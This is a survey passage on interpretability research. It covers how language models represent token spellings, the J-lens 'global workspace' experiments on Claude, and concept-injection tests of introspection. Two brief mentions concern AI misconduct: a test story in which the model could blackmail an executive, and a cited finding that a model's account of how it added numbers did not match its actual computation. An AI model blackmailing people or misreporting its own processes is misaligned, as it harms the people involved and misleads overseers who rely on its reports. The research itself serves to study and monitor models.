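Grouping patches into objects is closer to forming chunks than to breaking them up. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal for this grouping weakens with distance. The probe's accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe also grouped a part, such as a mug's handle, with the whole object as strongly as it grouped two patches of the whole. Splitting requires the opposite, but Singal had trained the probe to recognise whole objects, so the models may represent parts in a way it wasn't designed to find.

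## Can a language model split a token into its letters?

Tokens are a good test case for splitting because nobody disputes what their parts are, whereas people could disagree about whether "elephant" divides into size and furriness. The word "strawberry" divides into ten letters, but a language model doesn't receive those letters as input.

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The usual method for building its vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rarer words consist of several. "Strawberry" typically becomes "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). Each token has a number, which selects its vector, or embedding. The numbers are arbitrary,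 so the model has to learn in training that "berry" contains two r's.

### How models join tokens into words

A word's tokens often make little sense by themselves. Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A model has to combine these tokens to use the word's meaning, and Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs of this process in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a long word or a name such as "Star Wars", even for the current token, but it didn't fall this way at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

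Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for that representation. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the residual stream at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. By layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. For words that have no token of their own, they inserted the vector from the last token into a new prompt and had the model repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote all the word's tokens correctly in 64% of cases.

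This is a kind of unpacking, since the model turned one vector into several tokens in order. It also shows that a model can recover parts that a linear probe has trouble reading. But training constantly has models write familiar words token by token, and for about 23% of the words, no layer gave the correct output. Recall of known words therefore explains the result at least as well as a general method of splitting does.

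In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this joining in more detail. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied one attention layer's output at "or" from "poor" into "error", the final vector moved 53% of the way towards the one for "poor". For pairs that shared their first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings in a signal from the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Attention and the MLP had the same roles in twelve models.

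Kaplan and colleagues proposed that MLP layers retrieve whole words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter dispute this because scaling the MLP's output up or down changed the word's representation gradually, with no sudden step. That evidence seems weak, since scaling a vector retrieved from a lexicon would probably have a gradual effect too.

### Chunks as recurring patterns

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, looked for joined units by searching for patterns of activity that recur across many parts of a network. They started with small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They sorted each neuron's values into clusters, wrote the network's state as a string of cluster numbers, and merged states that often followed one another, much as byte-pair encoding merges characters.

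In one experiment, a network learned sequences containing the "words" ABCD, GHI and JKLMN. It then had to learn ABCDLMN, which joins ABCD to the last three letters of JKLMN, and did poorly. In a second copy of the network, Wu and colleagues replaced the hidden state after D with the state that normally follows J and K, so the network continued with L. This copy predicted the new sequence more accurately, though some of the gain was automatic because the replacement forced the network to predict L correctly. The network already had a way of continuing with LMN, but the researchers had to put it in the right state to do so.

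For Llama 3 8B, they averaged the model's activations over many appearances of a word, such as "cheese", and kept the set C of entries that stayed close to the average every time. They counted the word as present when

|h_C − h̄_C|² / d ≤ Δ

Here h_C is the current values of those entries, h̄_C is their averages, d is the length of the full activation vector, and Δ is a threshold set on training data. The method detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" at every layer with few false alarms, and did better than latents from a released sparse autoencoder. Setting the entries to a word's pattern shifted the model's text towards that topic, and setting them to zero could make the model avoid the word.

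"Cheesecake" had a different pattern from "cheese" and "cake", as one would expect if the model handles it as a unit. But this version of the method needs a researcher to choose the word, and it doesn't split the word into parts. Another version, which doesn't split chunks either, learned 2,000 patterns per layer without labels, though an earlier paper on the method, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), lists capturing chunks of several tokens this way as future work.

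### How spelling gets into the embeddings

*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) found that probes could often predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) repeated the test with token lengths matched. Accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing.

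To find out how models learn to split tokens into letters, Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text. Accuracy was 66.7% with ordinary text and 53.8% when they replaced each token with a fixed random string, which removed any link between spelling and meaning. When they randomised every letter in the text, accuracy was 58.2%, although the text no longer had any spelling patterns to learn.

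The remaining clue came from the tokenizer. If it merges "b" and "c" early, a token ending in "b" will rarely come just before one starting with "c", so a token's neighbours give some information about its letters. In a further test with a simplified tokenizer, the probe scored 62.4% on randomised text, but only 50.1% when Sato and Sasano also replaced the tokens at random, which removed this clue.

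Models must rely on such indirect clues because people rarely write down how a word is spelled. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare spellings to other facts too obvious to mention. They trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks, twelve of which involved letters, such as deleting a letter or reversing a word. The letter skills appeared suddenly and late in training, and even later with larger vocabularies. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) gave models better clues by splitting the same text into tokens in different ways during training, and the models learned more about spelling.

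### Where the letters appear

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of them correctly and the weakest model 58.9%. Probes on the embeddings identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, which fits the earlier finding that a probe could identify first letters inside Gemma 2 2B. For later letters, the probes were much less accurate than the models' own spelling.

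Hiraoka and Inui then used a probe at each layer to predict the next letter from the current position, such as "k" once a model had written "t o" for "token". Accuracy jumped at a "breakthrough" layer, which was a little before the middle of Llama 3 8B. In three of the four models, attention to the original token was also highest at this layer, so the models may go back to the token for each letter instead of splitting it only once. The high accuracy in the last layers is less surprising, because a model that spells well must represent the next letter there to write it.

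A probe like this can't show whether the letter was stored with the word or worked out in response to the prompt. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in 16 models. They read letters from a word's own tokens in a sentence that didn't ask about the word, and from the end of a prompt that asked for a particular letter. They subtracted from each result the best accuracy possible from simple properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

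About 70% of what Acharya and colleagues could read from the word's tokens was already in the embeddings. This included the last letter, which seems to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's findings. But many words end in the same token, and Acharya and colleagues split their training and test data by word rather than by token, so the probe may have partly learned which letter goes with each token.

Asking the question added a second signal in the later half of the network, and this signal grew with model size. For the last letter, accuracy above the floor was:

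| Model | At the word, no question | At the answer, when asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 points | 25.7 points |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 34.4 points | 43.4 points |

In large models, the letter was easier to read at the answer than at the word. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether these models compute something new, combine information from several tokens, or only rewrite the letter information in a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Word length is a clearer case of information assembled at the answer, because probes read it no better than the floor from the word's tokens but read it well once the prompt asked for it.

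### How well models count letters

Counting how often a letter occurs in a word requires more than knowing the spelling. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to do this, and took the first token of the reply as the answer. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes read the correct count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time, and the final layers lowered the probability of the right answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often encode the count and then suppress it.

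That 80% may overstate what the models encode. Acharya and colleagues found that word length alone was a useful clue in their first counting test, because only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times. Probes beat such clues in just 2 of 16 models. When they rebuilt the test to remove the main shortcuts, probes beat the remaining clues in 14 of 16. The models do seem to encode some information about the count, but raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much.

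Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, several of which were almost perfect at deciding whether a word contains a letter. When the task was to give a word's length without any worked examples, accuracy depended heavily on the number of tokens:

| English words | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
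| --- | --- | --- |
| One token | 97.7% | 100% |
| Six or more tokens | 46.2% | 75% |

Single-token words were easy even though their letters are hidden, which suggests that hidden letters are not the only problem. Models may have learned the lengths of common words, though single-token words are also usually shorter. Hidden letters do still seem to matter. Random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, probably because their tokens contain fewer letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) similarly found that questions about a letter's position were harder when the letter was inside a longer token.

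*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports tests of leading commercial models from November 2025. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 could count the r's in "strawberry", but models still made mistakes with misspelled or invented words. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. These were a few hand-picked examples from models that are now a year old, so they are weak evidence of how often the newest models fail.

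### A table or an operation?

Token numbers are arbitrary, so a model has to store the letters of each token somewhere, in some kind of table. It remains uncertain how general the step that reads this table is. A model might store every spelling in the same format and have one circuit that extracts whichever letter a task requires, which would be close to a general operation for splitting tokens into letters. Or it might have learned separate routines for tasks such as spelling a token in order or naming its first letter, each with its own access to the stored information.

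Some evidence suggests that language models represent letters in a format shared across words. A single probe can read letters from words it wasn't trained on, and the late signal in large models could come from a general step that reads letters.

Separate routines explain other results better. Hiraoka and Inui cite earlier studies in which models that could spell a whole token often failed to name the letter at a given position, which should be easy if spelling made all the letters available. Hiraoka and Inui also found that the neurons involved in producing the first letter differed from those involved in producing later ones. They concluded that spelling is a learned task that won't extend to unfamiliar ones such as spelling backwards, but they didn't test those tasks.

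Acharya and colleagues tested whether a different question about the same word, with a numerical answer, also made the last letter readable. That question produced only 8% of the full effect, while about 70% depended on asking for the last letter itself. Questions about letters therefore don't seem to make every letter in the token readable. The results are still consistent with a general circuit that retrieves only the requested letter, and they draw no conclusion about the mechanism.

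Models of about 7 billion parameters seem more likely to rely on stored spellings and several partly separate routines, while larger ones may have something more general. A cleaner test would add a new token to a trained model, teach the model only to spell it in order, and then ask for its fourth letter without letting the model write anything else first. If this worked for many new tokens, it would be good evidence for a general operation.

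### Writing the letters out

When a model writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter becomes a token at its own position, and later steps can attend to any of them. The model still needs the stored spelling to write the letters, but afterwards it can work from its own text, as with writing "large" for the elephant. Counting the r's then means counting separate items. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model counted separate items correctly up to 317, apart from a few slips. Format also matters. Another model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with section signs (§).

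A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *State Stream Transformer* gives an example in which a model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then reported two R's.

Models also tend to join separate letters back into words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary quiz questions as single characters without word boundaries. The researchers could identify between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the models' activations, depending on the model and the questions. When they removed the directions for these tokens from the early layers onwards, the models answered far fewer questions correctly, so the models relied on the rebuilt words even though the input contained every letter.

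## Can a model bring a hidden property into a form it can report?

A token's letters are hidden from a language model from the start, but a model can also work out a property itself and act on it without representing it in a form it can readily put into words. For example, to continue a text whose lines are all about the same width, a model has to track how many characters are already on the current line so that it breaks the line in the right place. It never writes this number down, but it can usually answer if someone asks how long the line is.

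In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied what changes inside a model when it gets a question like this. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the J-lens, the same method Shone and Dunlap used to put the outputs of neurons into words. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a small part of its information to many specialised processes, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

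### From an activation to a list of words

The J-lens starts from the effect of a small nudge to h, the residual stream's vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. If the nudge is small enough, these changes are proportional to it, and the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, gives the proportions.

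On a single text, this matrix mixes up what a direction generally makes the model likely to say with the use that this text makes of it. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for instance, a nudge towards "spider" should mainly raise the score of "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore took the average over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of positions:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

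Suppose the nudge raises the score of "spider" by 1 in four texts out of ten, raises the score of "8" by 1 in another text, and changes neither score in the other five. On average, it raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 and the score of "8" by 0.1, so the direction counts mainly as a "spider" direction.

The last step applies the model's own output matrix, W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of every token in the vocabulary. Each row of the product WJ is one token's J-lens vector, the direction that makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. A word can therefore rank highly even if the model doesn't output it next, or ever.

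An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly. This works in the last few layers but gets worse in earlier ones, where the model uses somewhat different directions for the same things. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it gives the answer without the intermediate steps. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from almost the first layer.

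J-lens lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just show the next token. The interesting lists come from layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so sums of J-lens vectors can produce any activation, and in many different ways. To pick out a part of the activation that consists of words, Gurnee and colleagues had to limit the sum:

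h ≈ Σ aᵢvᵢ, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them are above zero

Each vᵢ is a J-lens vector, and k is usually 25 or less. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce. A sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of sum, but this dictionary needs no training because its entries follow from the model's weights and vocabulary. For a given activation, a search algorithm looks for the closest such sum. That sum is the activation's J-space part, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

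The figure of 25 comes from adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the copy no more than a random direction would, which typically happened at about 25 vectors in the middle layers. Together, those vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

Several directions can express the same idea, so 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared near the top of the J-lens list anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two did at any single layer.

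To test whether the model uses a word's direction, the researchers swap its strength in the activation with that of another word's direction. Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The activation is then 2 × spider + 0 × ant, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5) that lies outside the plane of the two directions. Swapping the strengths 2 and 0 and leaving the remainder unchanged gives 0 × spider + 2 × ant + (0, 0, 5), which is (1.2, 1.6, 5).

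### Which part of a concept does the work

In a simple test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens list just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model named rugby. The definition of the lens nearly guarantees this result, so they also tried a harder version.

They first computed a vector for each concept without using the lens. They took the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swap, exchanging only one part at a time.

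They did the same for questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the animal that spins webs. Here the vector for the intermediate concept came from averaging activations over various prompts that implied it, and the J-space part held about 10 to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often each swap worked:

| What the researchers swapped | Concept the model reports | Unspoken step in a question |
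| --- | --- | --- |
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For reports, a swap counted as a success if the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers. For questions, the answer that fitted the new concept had to be the most likely.

The researchers scaled all the swaps in the report tests to the same size. At natural size, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, so the comparison might understate the remainder's effect. But in a related test, they added a concept to the activations and asked the model what it detected. The remainder rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength.

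The question results are more informative because the lens selects directions for their effect on output, so it's unsurprising that those directions control what the model reports. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, even though the model never outputs "spider". In a separate set of 50 such questions, swapping J-lens vectors gave the intended answer 70% of the time.

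Swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", so that the swap brought in the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In arithmetic, intermediate results also appeared before the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 near the end.

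The fall from 28% to 6% in the last two rows shows that the remainder changed the answer mostly when the researchers let the J-space change with it. So later layers seem to have taken information about the concept from outside the J-space and written it back as word directions. But the researchers made the split into two parts themselves, using a search algorithm outside the model to find the J-space part. The model's layers only responded differently to the two parts once they had been separated.

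### One direction, many uses

If the J-space works like a shared notice board, many circuits should be able to use the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several prompts about France and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the answers for capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and Yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit shouldn't have changed all four answers.

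The swap worked best for countries, though. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers outside it or use number directions that don't match any single token.

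The weights give some idea of how one direction can reach so many circuits. MLP layers in the middle of the model amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but gave no such boost to the output directions of single neurons. A small group of attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between positions with unusual strength and accuracy. Disabling the top 1% of heads on this measure changed the J-lens lists considerably, but it changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

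The country swaps are good evidence of availability, since one edit changed several unrelated answers. But they made a whole country available, not a part of one. Properties that the model normally uses without naming are more useful for learning about parts.

### Properties that stay silent until a question asks for them

Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same short passage after two different questions. In one example, the passage broke off where an adjective had to follow. When asked which word came next, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was near the top of the J-lens list at any position in the passage. When asked which part of speech came next, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared there at three positions.

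Tense gave the same result. The model continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lists, but the word did appear if the model was asked when the events took place. Four more examples, on British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone, followed the same pattern. The model's next word always fitted the property, so the model must have used the property under both questions.

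These are single examples, and they depend on reading the lens without changing anything. The test with line length went further. It used the same kind of passage with three tasks, and for each task the researchers also swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens lists | Answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
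| Say how long the line is | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line's length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, so 65 is slightly off, but it is still in the sixties. In the third task, the model never output a number, yet numbers appeared at even more positions than when it had to state the length. It needed the number to find the first letter of "forty-six", and its answer changed to match the swap. Across eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly almost every time, and the swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks.

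The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because when the J-space contains no numbers, the edit has almost nothing to swap and could hardly have had an effect. The stronger evidence is that the model broke the lines correctly even when no number appeared in the lists.

Another experiment avoids this problem, because the property's name was present in every task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often whichever task followed. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect whether a sentence in another language had been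 inserted. The swap did not change the passage, so the model could still get the language from there when it continued the text. It could also have done so when naming the language, but it answered "French" instead. The results were similar across eight passages.

So a model can use a property whose name is absent, and a name can also be present without the model using it. In a third experiment that separated the name from the property, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens lists, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code. The reverse happened with tense, where a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the corresponding probe while "past" stayed far down the list.

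This makes the J-lens lists harder to interpret. A name in the J-space may describe a property the model has found in the text, or one it represents only because of an instruction in the prompt. For line length, the correct answers show that the number reflected the text.

The researchers also removed the J-space more broadly by deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest form of this deletion reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken step, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. Its text could then hold the intermediate results, much as spelling out a word gives a model letters to work with.

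### How close this comes to splitting a unit

The line-length result is the closest yet to a model making a part explicit on demand. When the task changes but the passage stays the same, a quantity that had been guiding line breaks appears in a form the model can use for at least two other tasks. The swap shows that the model does use it for those tasks. This is direct evidence of one of the four abilities, reporting, and some evidence of another, making a part available. Similarly, in earlier work, asking large models for a letter made it easier to read from their later layers, but those experiments didn't show that the models used the extra signal.

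It isn't certain that the model translates the count it uses for line breaks into number words. It might instead count the characters again by a separate route when a task requires the number. Researchers could test this by changing the line-break count and seeing whether the reported length changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues say that they haven't identified the mechanism that brings a representation into the J-space. Until someone does, nobody can disable it and check whether the model loses only the ability to bring hidden properties into a form it can report.

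Naming a property also falls short of dividing a chunk on request. A model that answers "large" when asked about an elephant's size has named one part, but to divide the chunk it would also need the other parts, in a form it could recombine. In these experiments, the question determined which property to name, and the model returned only that value, which it could do without separating the other properties mixed into the same activations.

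The words in a J-lens list are often associations rather than parts. When the input was only "shark", the model's J-space contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the list consisted mainly of animal names, including many that were not in the input, so the model seems to represent the category by activating its members.

The lists also leave out which words belong together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active, but the lens can't show that eight is the number of legs and that the legs are the spider's. A real list of parts would need to record this, at least when a text describes several things at once.

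In one experiment, a model did not separate a mixture of two countries into its parts. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's token vector with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation lay between those for the two countries, in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. Even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible, the activation usually settled on one country, and which one depended on the sentence. The blend is an artificial input, and a sentence with room for only one destination favors settling on one country. Still, the network discarded one component of the blend, whereas separating them would have kept both.

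### What the lens can miss

Each J-lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. When the model processed a story in which it could blackmail an executive, the J-lens list included "black", and a reader had to guess that this meant "blackmail". For questions whose unspoken step was photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot".

To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, then corrected for what the passages had in common. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for long and short words, while the J-lens got much worse as words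 took more tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

They also trained a more compute-intensive "oracle lens", which describes an activation in short phrases. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one of the phrases was "this dosage be toxic". Such a phrase shows how some of the concepts fit together, but it comes from a separately trained model. The sum of the directions for such phrases also explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, after a step that gave each dimension equal weight.

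Even with longer names, the J-lens would miss anything that many circuits share but that never has much influence on the model's words, because it finds directions through their effect on what the model says. If a model did split its units into parts that have no names, the lens could be a poor tool for seeing it. The noise in the early layers could mean that those layers have nothing ready for the model to report, or that they represent such content in a way that one averaged matrix can't read. Some of the lens's lists make no sense to the researchers even in the middle layers.

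Gurnee and colleagues describe flexible processing as needing the J-space and automatic processing as not needing it, but they admit that they can't predict which kind a new task will require. The distinction could be circular if a task counts as automatic because the model can still do it after the J-space is removed.

### Replies and tests on other models

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory behind the study, replied to it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They single out the cases where a property such as line length enters the J-space only when a task requires it, calling them a "neat demonstration" of information passing from automatic to accessible. They also list differences from the brain. For example, the theory predicts special neurons with long connections, while the J-space is a set of directions across the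 same units that handle everything else. Brain activity can also sustain itself in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token.

As a warning about reports, Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work at Anthropic in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. A model may therefore be able to report the result of a computation but not the steps. Likewise, the model can state a line's length without being able to describe how it counted.

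Anthropic published this reply with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of the other two, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, accept that some representations are unusually accessible but question whether they form a single system. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, each through its own mechanism. The J-lens would pick up both kinds, because both affect later words. The lens also selects directions for their influence on output, which may partly explain why those directions have wide influence inside the network.

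The evidence so far is consistent with a model having either one general way of making properties explicit or a separate way for each. If the J-space has shared machinery for admitting properties, line length, tense and part of speech may all pass through the same step. Otherwise, each may have its own learned route, like the separate spelling routines that some experiments on letters suggested.

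The third reply is by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts to compute the lens. They report that the main claims held up. The replication matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about its structure, some of which may not carry over to other models.

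In some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. We would expect this if the two shared a general component, such as a "Frenchness" common to France and Paris. In that case, the swap wouldn't show two separate steps of reasoning. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for the Claude results, because swapping the intermediate concept was clearly more effective there in the relevant layers.

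Nanda also suggests why some properties have a shared direction and others don't. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, they all benefit from a common direction. If only one circuit reads what another produces, the two can use any private direction. The character count behind line breaks could be such a case, since ordinary text rarely requires it for anything else. This would explain why the number is absent until a question requires it, but not how the model then gets it into the shared form.

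Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens, the J++ lens, designed to reduce the noise that some token positions add to the averaged Jacobian. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also replaces ordinary gradients with relevance propagation, the family of methods that Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens, though their short announcement gives no figures. The result is still a single matrix at each layer, so it should give cleaner lists of words without showing how the words fit together.

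## Can a model detect and name a concept placed in its activations?

A model that reports the length of a line might have recounted the characters to answer the question. Researchers can avoid this kind of doubt by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations, leaving the text unchanged, and asking the model whether it notices anything. The text contains no clue about the concept, so a reliably correct report has to depend on the activations.

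The J-space experiments borrowed this kind of injection from an earlier Anthropic test of introspection, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Introspection here means that a model accurately reports its internal state and that the report depends causally on that state.

### The injection test

Lindsey made each concept's vector much as the J-space study did, from the residual stream at one layer after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread.":

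v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

In the test itself, Lindsey added this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The constant α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

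Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. In some failures, the concept influenced the reply even though the model didn't report detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections made the replies incoherent.

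Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. If a model says it is a transformer only because it was trained to, its report is accurate but not grounded. The state must influence the report internally, which rules out a model inferring its state from what it has already written. Finally, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, such as a representation of "a thought about love", and not simply from a tendency to say "love".

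This last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers strengthen "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may say "I am thinking about" and then the word that the injection made most likely. A yes-or-no question helps because a "bread" vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers. In another version, the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. The model still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Lindsey treats these results as indirect evidence and did not look for the metacognitive representation itself.

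The 20% figure combines noticing a change with naming it. Later experiments measured the two separately, and some also tested whether the model could say where the change was.

### Detecting that something changed

In small models, a yes-or-no test can be badly misleading. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its detection accuracy seemed to reach 97.3%. But the injections had made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, even to factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones.

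Larger models do better. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

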